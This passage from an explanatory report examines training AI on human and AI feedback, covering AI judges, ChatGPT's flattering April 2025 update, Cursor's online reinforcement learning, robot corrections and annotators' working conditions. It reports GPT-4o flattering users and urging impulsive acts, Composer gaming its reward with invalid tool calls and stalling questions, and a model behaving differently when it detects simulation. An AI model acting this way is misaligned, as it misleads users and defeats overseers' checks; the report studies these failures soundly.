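The same annotators labelled a different subset of the data under each condition, and the subsets differed in usefulness by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from checking facts and running code, not from human opinion alone. After eight rounds involving people, Liu and colleagues expanded the training data to 26 million pairs using only AI judges and reward models.

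### Written criteria and their gaps

In Constitutional AI, 16 principles guided all 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness. The number of principles did not significantly affect how harmless the rewritten replies were, although using all 16 seemed to make the reward model more robust.

More detailed criteria can improve the trained model. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, an AI judge chose the better of two summaries. In another, it had definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage, and reasoned before choosing. Raters preferred summaries from the model trained with the second judge 59% of the time, or 55% after adjustment for length. The extra reasoning may explain part of this preference. For helpfulness and harmlessness, detailed instructions barely changed how often the judge agreed with people.

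Reward models trained on plain comparisons remain competitive with those that apply rubrics. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models identify the best answer, the best version of the rubric-based LMUnit scored 82.1. Liu and colleagues' main model, which is about a ninth of that size and was trained only on comparisons, scored 84.1. LMUnit was better on factual accuracy (87.2 against 84.6) but much worse on whether answers followed precise instructions (54.4 against 66.2). The models' training data also differed, so these scores don't isolate the effect of rubrics.

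In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), two to six people annotate a pair of reference replies to each training prompt, and an AI judge uses their annotations whenever it scores new replies to that prompt. The judge compares every pair of new replies on a scale from −2 to 2, and a reply's reward is its average margin over the others. With eight new replies, the same annotations guide 28 comparisons. The study's alternative is a reward model trained on all the annotations, which can also score replies to prompts that nobody has annotated.

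A model can exploit anything the criteria leave out. Suppose a rubric gives a point for showing concern, and a reassuring sentence earns that point in 30% of conversations. If no criterion penalises irrelevant reassurance, adding the sentence to every answer raises the average score. Similarly, when Bai and colleagues trained their chatbots for too long, the chatbots became too harsh and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

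Human feedback leaves gaps too, as the evasive chatbots showed. In Lee and colleagues' study, models trained on human or AI feedback often ended their summaries with stray full stops or spaces, possibly because the reward models gave such summaries higher scores. The researchers removed these characters before showing the summaries to raters.

### People who correct an AI's draft

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts defined the criteria and corrected the AI's work. More than 100 filmmakers, game designers and other professionals helped define about 200 features of video, such as the difference between zooming in and moving the camera forward. Annotators mark these features, and an AI model drafts a caption from them. The annotator writes a critique explaining what is wrong and how to fix it, and the model rewrites the caption.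 A vague critique tends to produce a poor caption, so the annotator revises the critique until the caption is accurate.

Captioning one video this way takes about 15 minutes, as long as untrained workers took to write captions from scratch. But the captions average 405 words instead of 110 and are much more accurate.

The project then tested whether the source and quality of the critiques affect a model trained on them. It measured how closely the model's captions matched the wording of human-corrected ones (BLEU-4, where higher is better) and how often the model scored a corrected caption above the original draft:

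| Critiques used in training | Caption match | Corrected caption scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Human, checked by a reviewer | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Human, not checked | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Human, with the suggested fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw the video | 12.7 | 62.0% |
| Human, with necessary corrections removed | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Human, with errors added | 12.1 | 47.1% |
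| Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the draft | 10.9 | 44.5% |

These tests favour the human critiques because the reference captions came from the same process, so a model trained on those critiques would learn similar wording. This bias doesn't explain why removing fixes or adding errors did so much damage, since the altered critiques were made from the same human ones.

Annotators earn $30 for ten videos, plus $5 if they are at least 90% accurate on every task. They lose $5, $10 or $15 if their accuracy on any task falls to 70%, 50% or 30%. Reviewers earn between $15 and $35 for the same ten videos, with higher pay when there are more mistakes to correct. The two payments always add up to $50, so each $5 that an annotator loses goes to the reviewer. This encourages reviewers to look carefully, but also to report mistakes that aren't there. Annotators can appeal, and managers check reviewers'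 work at random.

Captioning and reviewing all 4,000 or so videos would cost around $20,000 at $50 for ten videos. Cen and colleagues report that their largest cost was training annotators, who typically needed one and a half to three months of paid practice. Captioning pays about $12 an hour before bonuses and deductions. If training paid the same for 20 hours a week, it would cost about $1,600 to $3,100 per person, or $31,000 to $62,000 for the roughly 20 people, out of more than 600 applicants, who went on to write captions.

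The training cost is easier to justify if the resulting model can do much more of the work. Cen and colleagues used theirs to caption about 150,000 more videos, then trained a video generator on those captions. The generator followed detailed prompts better than one trained on the original model's captions.

### AI judges that share mistakes

The main objection to AI feedback is that a model trained on it can learn the AI judge's errors, and a second AI that makes the same errors may then score the result as a success. Lee and colleagues warn that training may even amplify a judge's biases. In fields such as medicine and law, they would keep carefully trained human experts as the standard.

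Asking the same AI repeatedly doesn't solve this. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 judgements instead of 4 from the same model, its agreement with people changed by at most 0.4 points, as one would expect if most of the errors were systematic. Developers can counter position bias by swapping the order of two replies, but only because they know about that bias and can design a test for it.

The studies differ in how much they rely on people, both during training and in the final test:

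| Study | Human input in training | Who or what scored the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Principles, examples, many of the prompts and all comparisons of helpfulness | Crowdworkers |
| Lee and colleagues, AI feedback | Instructions and a few examples for the judge | Human raters |
| Xu and colleagues | 6–7% of the comparisons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the trained chatbots |
| Liu and colleagues | Checked comparisons, used as examples and tests for the AI | Seven benchmarks |
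| Cen and colleagues | Feature labels, critiques and reviews | Similarity to human-corrected captions |

The concern about scoring applies most directly to Xu and colleagues' result. With Claude as the judge, the chatbot trained on their mixture of labels beat a baseline with no preference training 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels. They attribute the difference to removing noisy human labels, but Claude's judgments might also favour the kind of answer that GPT-4o's labels encourage. The chatbot trained only on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2% of the time, so Claude wasn't simply favouring AI-labelled data. With 1,000 test prompts, chance alone would typically move the 2.4-point difference by about two points.

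Tasks with known answers can partly show whether AI feedback improves a model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an AI judge rates replies from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they follow instructions. After training on replies from an existing dataset, a model's score on school-level mathematics problems rose from 0.758 to 0.797. A shared preference for a certain style can't explain correct answers to these problems, so at least some of the improvement from AI feedback is real. Tact and good advice can't be tested this way.

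Using human raters avoids having one AI approve another, but the raters can share blind spots with the people whose judgements trained the model. Lee and colleagues' raters could check each summary against a short Reddit post, while Wen and colleagues' raters judged answers about long passages under time pressure. In Wen and colleagues' study, approval rose after training although the answers were correct no more often, so the training would have appeared successful in a final test based on human approval.

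## Records of systems that learn from people in use

Developers have trained chatbots, coding tools and robots on the reactions of people using them. Unlike paid annotators, who judge outputs on request, these people react while doing something else, such as asking for advice, writing code or keeping a robot on course. Almost all the evidence about the results of this training comes from the developers' own reports.

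### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once and gives each a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also used fresher data and changed the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

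A new signal can change a model's behaviour even if the old signals stay the same. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval has weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the frank reply earns more as long as

$$(1-w)\times0.2>w\times0.4,$$

which means that $w$ must be below one third. At 30% training favours the frank reply, and at 40% it favours the flattering one.

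Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

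The user trial was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

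### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knew what the update contained, what the tests had indicated and when it made each decision, but it was much less sure what had caused the flattery. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer, more cautious account three days later, OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

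To identify the cause, OpenAI could have retrained the model with one change left out at a time, but neither post reports such a test. According to the first post, OpenAI was already using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, so the April signal added to earlier uses of the same data. The experiments with simulated users who reward flattery make OpenAI's suspicion more plausible, but they don't show how much the clicks contributed here.

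OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial goes well. It also planned to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It did not promise to stop training on clicks, which it described as often useful. Both posts appeared within eight days of the release, too soon to show whether any of these measures worked.

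### Accepting a line of code

The code editor Cursor learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. In 2025 the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In the post's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

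$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. For any other threshold $t$, the rewards would be $1-t$ for an accepted suggestion and $-t$ for a rejected one.

This simple version favours obvious suggestions. A closing bracket that programmers accept 95% of the time earns 0.70 on average, while a ten-line function accepted 40% of the time earns only 0.15, though it would save far more typing. Cursor's actual reward accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

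An alternative is to filter the model's output without changing the model. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a small separate model to score suggestions and hid those below 15%. Cursor instead trains the model that writes the suggestions. Its training method needs responses to the current version, since the model may no longer make the suggestions that an older version made. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects users' responses and trains on them. Each round takes an hour and a half to two hours.

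The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because $0.79\times1.28=1.01$. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The main benefit would be fewer interruptions. Because training rewarded acceptance directly, a higher acceptance rate is weak evidence that the accepted code was better.

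Rejections can be harder to interpret than acceptances. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If the user is still reading a long suggestion at that point, the system records a rejection before the user has decided.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

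Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agentic model that edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version as often as every five hours. Each version first had to pass automated tests for serious regressions.

Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users. With the new training, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Whether an edit survives is better evidence of its value than whether someone accepted it. But the post doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error, so the two smaller changes could be due to chance.

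During training, Composer learned two ways to exploit the reward. The first involved invalid tool calls (a tool call is a command a model issues to read a file or run a program). Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, a task with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded example scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

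The second exploit was less obvious. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often useful, but the reward didn't limit them, and the share of responses that contained edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

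Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of exploitation easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users want their work done and will complain, so each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument is reasonable for faults that annoy people promptly, such as endless questions, but not for faults that people enjoy, such as flattery, or discover much later, such as a security hole.

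Simulations have their own problems, which is one reason to train on real use. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then behaves differently than in production.

### Taking over from a robot

When an operator takes over from a robot, the robot gets a warning that something was going wrong and an example of what to do about it. HIL-SERL, a system developed at the University of California, Berkeley, uses such takeovers in reinforcement learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the process:

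1. An operator steers the robot through successful and unsuccessful attempts for about five minutes. A classifier learns from the camera images to recognise when the task is complete, and this becomes the reward.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises. If it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, then lets it continue.

The system keeps two stores of data. The operator's corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Every training batch draws equally from both stores, so at least half its examples are human actions, even if the operator has hardly intervened for an hour.

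The robot estimates from the eventual reward how useful each action was, so it can replace a clumsy correction with something better instead of copying it. But if the operator repeatedly steers it from a bad position all the way to success, the robot can learn to overvalue bad positions. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against such long rescues, especially early in training.

In one paper, researchers trained robots on 12 tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a computer, fitting a timing belt and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, the timing belt took 6, and all 12 together took just under 24. These figures include pauses and computing time but not the demonstrations. Someone supervised the practice on most tasks, but the paper doesn't give the hours they spent controlling the robot.

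Each trained robot succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Robots trained by imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt rather than 5.4. On ten of the tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over, and it received a similar number of corrections. When the researchers replaced the corrections in their own method with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the car dashboard task, but stayed at 100% on flipping an object in a pan.

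HIL-SERL did far worse in a later comparison. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, ran its public code on five new tasks, and it succeeded in 0% to 16.7% of attempts. HG-DAgger did better on all five, reversing the original ranking. On pushing a block into position, it succeeded in 86.7% of attempts, against 16.7% for HIL-SERL. The researchers were testing their own rival method, which reached 92% to 100%, and they adapted HIL-SERL's code to a different robot. Their method reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes, and if they gave HIL-SERL a similar amount of time, it had less than in most of the original experiments. The result still suggests that HIL-SERL's perfect scores depend on the task or on careful tuning.

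### Corrections that always count as good

In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied corrections to longer jobs. Its method, Recap, starts from a large model already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert operator watches some attempts and takes over when necessary (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π\*0.6*, 2025).

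A second model then learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action improves this forecast by enough, Recap labels it "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The robot trains on both kinds of action, with the label as part of its input. When it works by itself, it receives the positive label and so produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

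Corrections get the positive label automatically. Amin and colleagues say this makes sense if experts always provide good corrections, but that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. If an operator fumbles and takes 20 seconds over a step that the robot usually completes in 10, the robot still learns to treat those actions as good.

A correction can also come too late to address the real mistake. In an example from Physical Intelligence's web page on *π\*0.6* (2025), a robot picks up a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle and then can't fit it into an espresso machine. An operator who takes over during the insertion shows the robot how to recover. The forecast of remaining steps may reveal that the grasp was at fault.

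For box assembly, each of two rounds of training used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with interventions. The paper doesn't report the operators' hours. If an attempt lasted five to ten minutes, watching the 360 would have taken 30 to 60 hours per round, plus time for labelling and resetting the workspace. Output per hour fell after the first round but doubled by the end of the second, and the robot folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the ten-minute limit.

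It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the corrections, because the unassisted attempts contributed too. In another experiment, robots folding T-shirts and shorts improved their output by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts without any corrections. In a third, also without corrections, a robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it wouldn't otherwise try, but operators can't easily teach it to be faster.

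### From the laboratory to customers

By February 2026, robots running Physical Intelligence's models were folding laundry in a San Francisco laundromat and packing orders in warehouses. Remote staff took over when a robot had trouble. At the warehouses, these interventions also produced data for the next model. The two companies that operate the robots describe the results in Physical Intelligence (2026), published on the developer's website. Adding the laundry company's data to the model's initial training halved the number of interventions per load. But this data may have included much more than corrections, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from them.

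Larger fleets collect experience faster. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on 16 robots for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. The model averaged 0.95 out of 1 on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. On the four longest tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the researchers' version of Recap and 0.68 for training on demonstrations alone. A step on the long tasks could earn half a point if it needed a second try, so these scores aren't quite success rates. The method treated corrections as ordinary experience and based the reward on whether the attempt succeeded, so a bad correction didn't automatically count as good.

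The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) learn only from their own actions, without human corrections. Operators reset the workspace and record whether each attempt succeeded.

### Meaning, delay and reversibility

A thumbs-up, a press of the Tab key and a takeover give the learner very different information:

| | Rating a chatbot's reply | Accepting or rejecting code | Taking over from a robot |
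|---|---|---|---|
| What the action means | The user liked or disliked the reply, for any reason | The programmer does or doesn't want this edit now | The operator expects a failure and demonstrates an alternative |
| When the true outcome becomes clear | Perhaps weeks later, and the developer may never learn of it | Within minutes if a test fails, or months later if a bug is hidden | Usually at the end of the attempt, seconds or minutes later |
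| What people can undo | The developer can withdraw the model, but the user may already have acted on its advice | The programmer can delete the edit, but not the harm done by faulty code after release | The operator can put an object back, but can't undo a breakage |

The delay matters more when updates are frequent. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, which is fast enough for a five-hour update cycle. But if a bug takes a week to appear, Cursor could have released 33 newer versions by then, all trained on data in which the faulty edit counted as a success. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

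Robots provide the clearest outcomes, but each outcome takes more human time. A developer can limit how long a mistake in the data affects later models. Physical Intelligence starts each round from the same pretrained model rather than the model from the previous round, which it found useful for preventing gradual drift. A bad correction stays in the data, but the developer can remove it before the next round.

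### Consent

Someone who clicks a thumbs-down knows they are giving an opinion, though they may not expect it to train a model. A programmer who presses Tab is just writing code, and one who complains to Composer wants it to fix something. Cursor's two posts don't mention whether users agreed to this use of their responses or could refuse. The only opt-in described in OpenAI's two posts is the planned early trial for volunteers. Users may still have consented, because companies often handle consent in their terms of service or account settings.

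Training on live responses also requires people to use versions that the developer is still testing. OpenAI admits it didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users therefore had little reason to suspect that ChatGPT's sudden enthusiasm came from the update and not from the quality of their ideas. Under Cursor's system, the model may change several times in one working day.

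Letting people opt out would affect the training data as well as their privacy. If companies with sensitive code opted out, Cursor's models would learn mostly from other kinds of programming. The developer would then have to check separately that the models still worked well for those companies.

### Missing comparisons and selective disclosure

OpenAI and Cursor compared new versions with old ones on real users. These trials measure the combined effect of everything that changed between versions. To isolate the effect of user feedback, a developer would have to train two versions of the same update, one with the feedback and one without, and assign users to them at random. None of the posts describes such a trial. The HIL-SERL experiments tested training without corrections, but in a laboratory where the surroundings varied little. The laundromat and warehouse reports include no comparable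 group of robots trained without corrections.

Developers also decide what to disclose. OpenAI explained its use of clicks in detail after it had to withdraw a model, and it might never have published a post about a less noticeable shift in behaviour. Cursor described two exploits it had found and fixed, but it may have missed others or chosen not to mention them. The warehouse company reports that a robot worked a full shift with 96.4% autonomy, but doesn't explain how it selected that shift.

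Outsiders can't resolve even simple discrepancies without the underlying logs. Physical Intelligence reports in its paper that its robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, but reports on its website that the robot made drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., or 18 hours. These could be different runs, or one run with breaks.

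## Field studies of the people paid to supply feedback

Annotators are paid to supply feedback, unlike people who rate ChatGPT's replies or accept Cursor's suggestions in passing. The evidence about their work comes from surveys, interviews, company accounts and lawsuits. Nobody has a list of all annotators to sample from, so these sources can show that a condition exists but are poor evidence of how common it is. Most of the evidence also comes from people or organizations with a stake in what it shows.

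The main survey in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Communications Workers of America. The Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of that union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 people in depth. A union that hopes to organise these workers may hear more from the dissatisfied ones. Even in a random sample of 160, a figure such as 26% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

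Journalists' interviews give more detail but can't be turned into percentages. Josh Dzieza spoke with dozens of professionals who train AI models for a feature in The Verge, according to the article-recommendation site Longreads. According to a Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), most of them asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports on annotators and their organisers in Nairobi.

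The best-documented company is Mercor, a San Francisco firm that recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers. Most of the figures about it come from Mercor itself, which was raising money in the months it released them.

### From labels to rubrics

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI for take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour, so the workers received 11% to 16% of it. Some of the rest went on managers, offices and other costs.

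Low-paid labelling continues, but developers have now also paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics for work that a program can't check, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. Dzieza's feature links this spending on specialists to a worry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable.

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment business that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. It changed direction when AI developers kept asking it for experts. According to documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Riley (2026)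 reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that, according to Mercor's chief executive, annualised revenue (a shorter period's revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $2 billion in June. The $750 million that Mercor raised in November included a purchase of employees' shares, and the company hasn't disclosed how much was new capital.

Mercor's competitors are growing too. Handshake, formerly just a job site for graduates, had annualised AI-training revenue of nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $5–10 million a year earlier, two people familiar with its finances told The Information.

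Mercor pays its contractors a much larger share of its revenue than Sama did. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, puts that share at about two thirds, or roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026. But Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If its forecast is right, contractors could receive at most 44% of revenue in 2030. Their hourly rates wouldn't necessarily fall, because Mercor also plans to earn more from products that need less human work, such as simulated software in which AI agents practise.

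The size of the workforce depends on whom one counts. Mercor's chief executive writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Yet the company told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, which is 0.6% of five million. Dividing the contractors' $410 million by 26 weeks and 30,000 people gives an average of about $525 a week. The figure is rough because the workforce probably changed during those months, but it suggests that many contractors work only a few hours a week. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports, for example, that San Francisco paediatrician Melania Poonacha spends ten hours a week on this work.

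### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Recruiters advertise higher pay than workers earn on average. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports offers of $100 an hour or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes higher offers, and Fast Company Middle East lists a wider range of Mercor jobs from around October 2025. A project described in Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* is at the bottom of the pay range.

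| Work | Advertised hourly rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| General practitioner in Ireland | $160–185 | Fast Company Middle East |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Legal expert | $90–120 | Fast Company Middle East |
| Recreation worker | $60–80 | Fast Company Middle East |
| Copywriter | From $45 | 凤凰网 |
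| Spanish-speaking marketing expert | $20–60 | Fast Company Middle East |
| General project for Meta | $16 | Business Insider |

A job advertisement doesn't show how many people get the job or how many hours they work. The top rates may also be temporary, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) suggests. Osvald Nitski, a product manager at Mercor, told Fast Company Middle East that software engineers now need experience in a niche programming language or very strong scores in coding contests. As models improve, fewer people know things that the models don't, so the best experts can earn high pay while everyone else gets less work.

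The workers in the US survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. The report's figure of $22,620 a year is the product of these two medians over 52 weeks. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Futurism appears to cite the same 86% as people who struggled to pay their bills, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports.

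Many annotators also spend unpaid time at their computers. In the survey, 66% waited at least three hours a week for tasks to appear and 26% waited more than eight, while only 30% said they were paid for such time. If someone works $P$ paid hours at wage $w$ and waits $U$ unpaid hours, their real hourly wage is

$$w\,\frac{P}{P+U}.$$

For a worker with the median wage and hours, three hours of unpaid waiting lowers effective pay from $15 to $13.59 an hour, and eight hours lowers it to $11.76. Unpaid training, which workers in the survey also complained about, lowers it further.

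Koebler writes that annotators in Kenya often earn just a few dollars a day. He gives no sample for this figure, and converting it to an hourly wage would require knowing how many hours they worked.

### Projects that end without notice

A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya had lost work in content marketing to AI when Mercor offered her a job. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Each task took hours. She enjoyed the work, thought the pay was good, and said it felt like having a real job.

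The project paused two days after Katya started, and a few days later a supervisor announced it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. When Mercor offered her another project on a Sunday evening, with an induction that began 45 minutes after she signed, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

Workers who lose a project may also return at a lower wage. In late 2025, Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, and offered contractors a similar one called Nova. Nova paid $16 an hour, 24% less than Musen's $21. According to Business Insider, many contractors had expected Musen to last the year. Mercor called some of the reported details inaccurate, without specifying which, and stressed that its work is temporary and project-based. In *Short Changed*, Wilkins quotes a worker who needed the income "even if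 it's demoralizing".

Mercor's reply describes the contract fairly, but under that contract the workers bear the risk. Because 91% of Mercor's revenue comes from one kind of customer, a change of plan at a single AI developer can leave thousands of people without work. A company that uses contractors can stop paying them the same day, whereas an employer would normally have to give notice or keep paying staff between projects.

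This flexibility may be an advantage for people with another income. The US survey found that workers value flexible and accessible work, and a hospital doctor with ten spare hours a week can manage without a particular project. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of full-time employees with evening jobs, people facing layoffs, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees, among others. An average satisfaction score for such a group would be a poor guide to the experience of either the doctor or Katya.

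### Monitoring and secrecy

Before her first project, Katya did a webcam interview with an AI called Melvin, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. Moneywise reports that other Mercor contractors have complained of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle".

Companies have some reason to monitor people who work from home and charge by the hour. They also need to know whether a person or a chatbot wrote an answer, which is hard to tell from the text alone. But software that records a whole screen can also capture private messages, and a contractor who objects may lose the job.

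Much less information flows in the other direction. Katya's managers didn't tell her whose model she was training or what the project was for, and referred only to "the client". AI developers may want to hide a new product from competitors, but the secrecy leaves annotators unable to decide whether they object to the customer and makes problems harder to report. Non-disclosure agreements, which forbid workers to discuss their work, can stop them from warning new recruits about a disturbing task.

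The Alphabet Workers Union and Kenya's Data Labelers Association (DLA) want to limit these agreements. The DLA also demands better pay, benefits and mental health services. In February 2026 it held a meeting in a Nairobi park to sign up members and help them tell their stories. Annotators who work at home under different project names have few other chances to compare conditions.

### Psychological harm

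Michael Geoffrey Asia, the DLA's secretary general, used to label pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day. In a second job, he impersonated various people in sexual conversations with lonely strangers, who may have thought they were talking to a chatbot or a real partner. He told Koebler that he developed insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder and sexual problems that damaged his marriage. Only the first job was annotation in the usual sense, and we can't tell from his account how much it contributed to these problems.

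The largest set of medical assessments comes from a lawsuit by former Facebook content moderators in Kenya. In December 2024, their lawyers filed reports by a psychiatrist who had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of the moderators. Moderators decide whether to remove posts, while annotators label training material, but both may look at violence and abuse for hours. Everyone assessed was a claimant, so the reports don't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general. To measure that, researchers would have to assess people before they started the job and follow them alongside similar workers who handled harmless material.

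When a client hires workers through a contractor, it can be unclear who is responsible for them. After the 2023 report about Sama, OpenAI said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse tasks without penalty. Workers told *Time* that the support was inadequate. Workers are also unlikely to refuse tasks if they fear getting no more work. In the US survey, only 23% had health insurance through their employer, so an annotator who needs treatment may have to pay for it.

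Removing people from this work isn't straightforward, because a filter for abusive text has to learn from examples. An AI model can now sort much of the material first, so people would see fewer items, but those might be the most ambiguous or extreme. Limiting daily exposure would reduce the harm to each person but expose more people.

### Whether conditions affect the answers

The US survey argues that poor conditions lead to riskier AI systems. It reports that 87% of workers regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. More than half of those with an estimated time for each task thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. These are the opinions of workers who know their jobs well. But the survey didn't check the accuracy of their work or compare workers who had more time with those who had less, so it didn't test whether poor conditions reduce quality.

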